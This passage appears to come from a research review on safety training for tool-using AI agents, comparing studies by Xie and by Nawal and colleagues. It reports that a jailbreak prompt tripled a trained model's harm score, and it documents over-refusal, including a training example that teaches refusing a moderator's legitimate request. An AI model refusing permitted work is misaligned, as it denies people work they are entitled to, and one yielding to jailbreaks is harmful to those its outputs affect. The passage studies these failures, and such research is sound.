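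This is encouraging, because the agents that Ding and colleagues tested seldom refused once they had begun a task. Training can evidently change that, at least in small models. But Xie and colleagues took the inserted text from a general collection of harmful content, so it may have been out of place in the tool result and easier to notice. If a user asks an agent to finish a file that contains a half-written threat, the threat fits the task and may be harder to notice.

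The trained Llama model was still vulnerable to an ordinary jailbreak prompt. On AgentHarm, the prompt lowered its refusal rate only from 76% to 66%, but tripled its harm score from 5% to 15%. It also refused less often in other languages, with a low of 68% in Spanish. When Xie and colleagues repeated each request 16 times, the model refused 68% of the requests every time.

Training also made the model refuse harmless tasks. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, Llama refused 14.8% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. With ten times as many of both, it refused 2.3%, and its harm score fell from 8.6% to 5.0%. The ratio was the same, so the improvement came from having more data. Xie and colleagues suspect that the smaller set had too few ordinary examples for the model to learn to use tools properly. They recommend no more than 20 ordinary examples for each safety example.

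The 2.3% may miss some kinds of wrongful refusal. In one training example, a user asks the agent to extract the text from an image for review and editing. The text is hostile to immigrants, and the example trains the model to refuse to share it. A content moderator could make the same request, so training on many such examples may lead a model to refuse the people who most need to read harmful material.

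Commercial developers face a similar trade-off, as Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 in coding showed.

Nawal and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment to test whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers, none of which involved tools. They then measured how often the models fetched a page for each kind of request.

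| Model | Change in calls for harmful requests | Calls for harmless requests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | down 61.5 points | 95–99% |
| Hermes-3-8B | down 54.8 points | 95–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | down 19.6 points | 95–99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | down | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | no clean result | stopped calling |
| Mistral-7B | no clean result | stopped calling |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no clean result | output broke down into repeated tool-call tokens |

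For the first three models, training on written refusals alone substantially reduced harmful calls and left nearly all the harmless ones. Safety training in chat can therefore affect tool calls, even though models often behave differently in the two settings. But the same training damaged tool use in the other four models. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and trained each model only once, so a different recipe or a second run might have given different results.

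The lack of tool-use examples in training may explain much of the damage. Xie and colleagues included about 200,000 such examples, and their models could still use tools well. A model trained only on written answers could learn to stop calling tools, which would also reduce its harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues therefore counted only the three models that still made harmless calls as evidence that refusals had carried over to tool calls.
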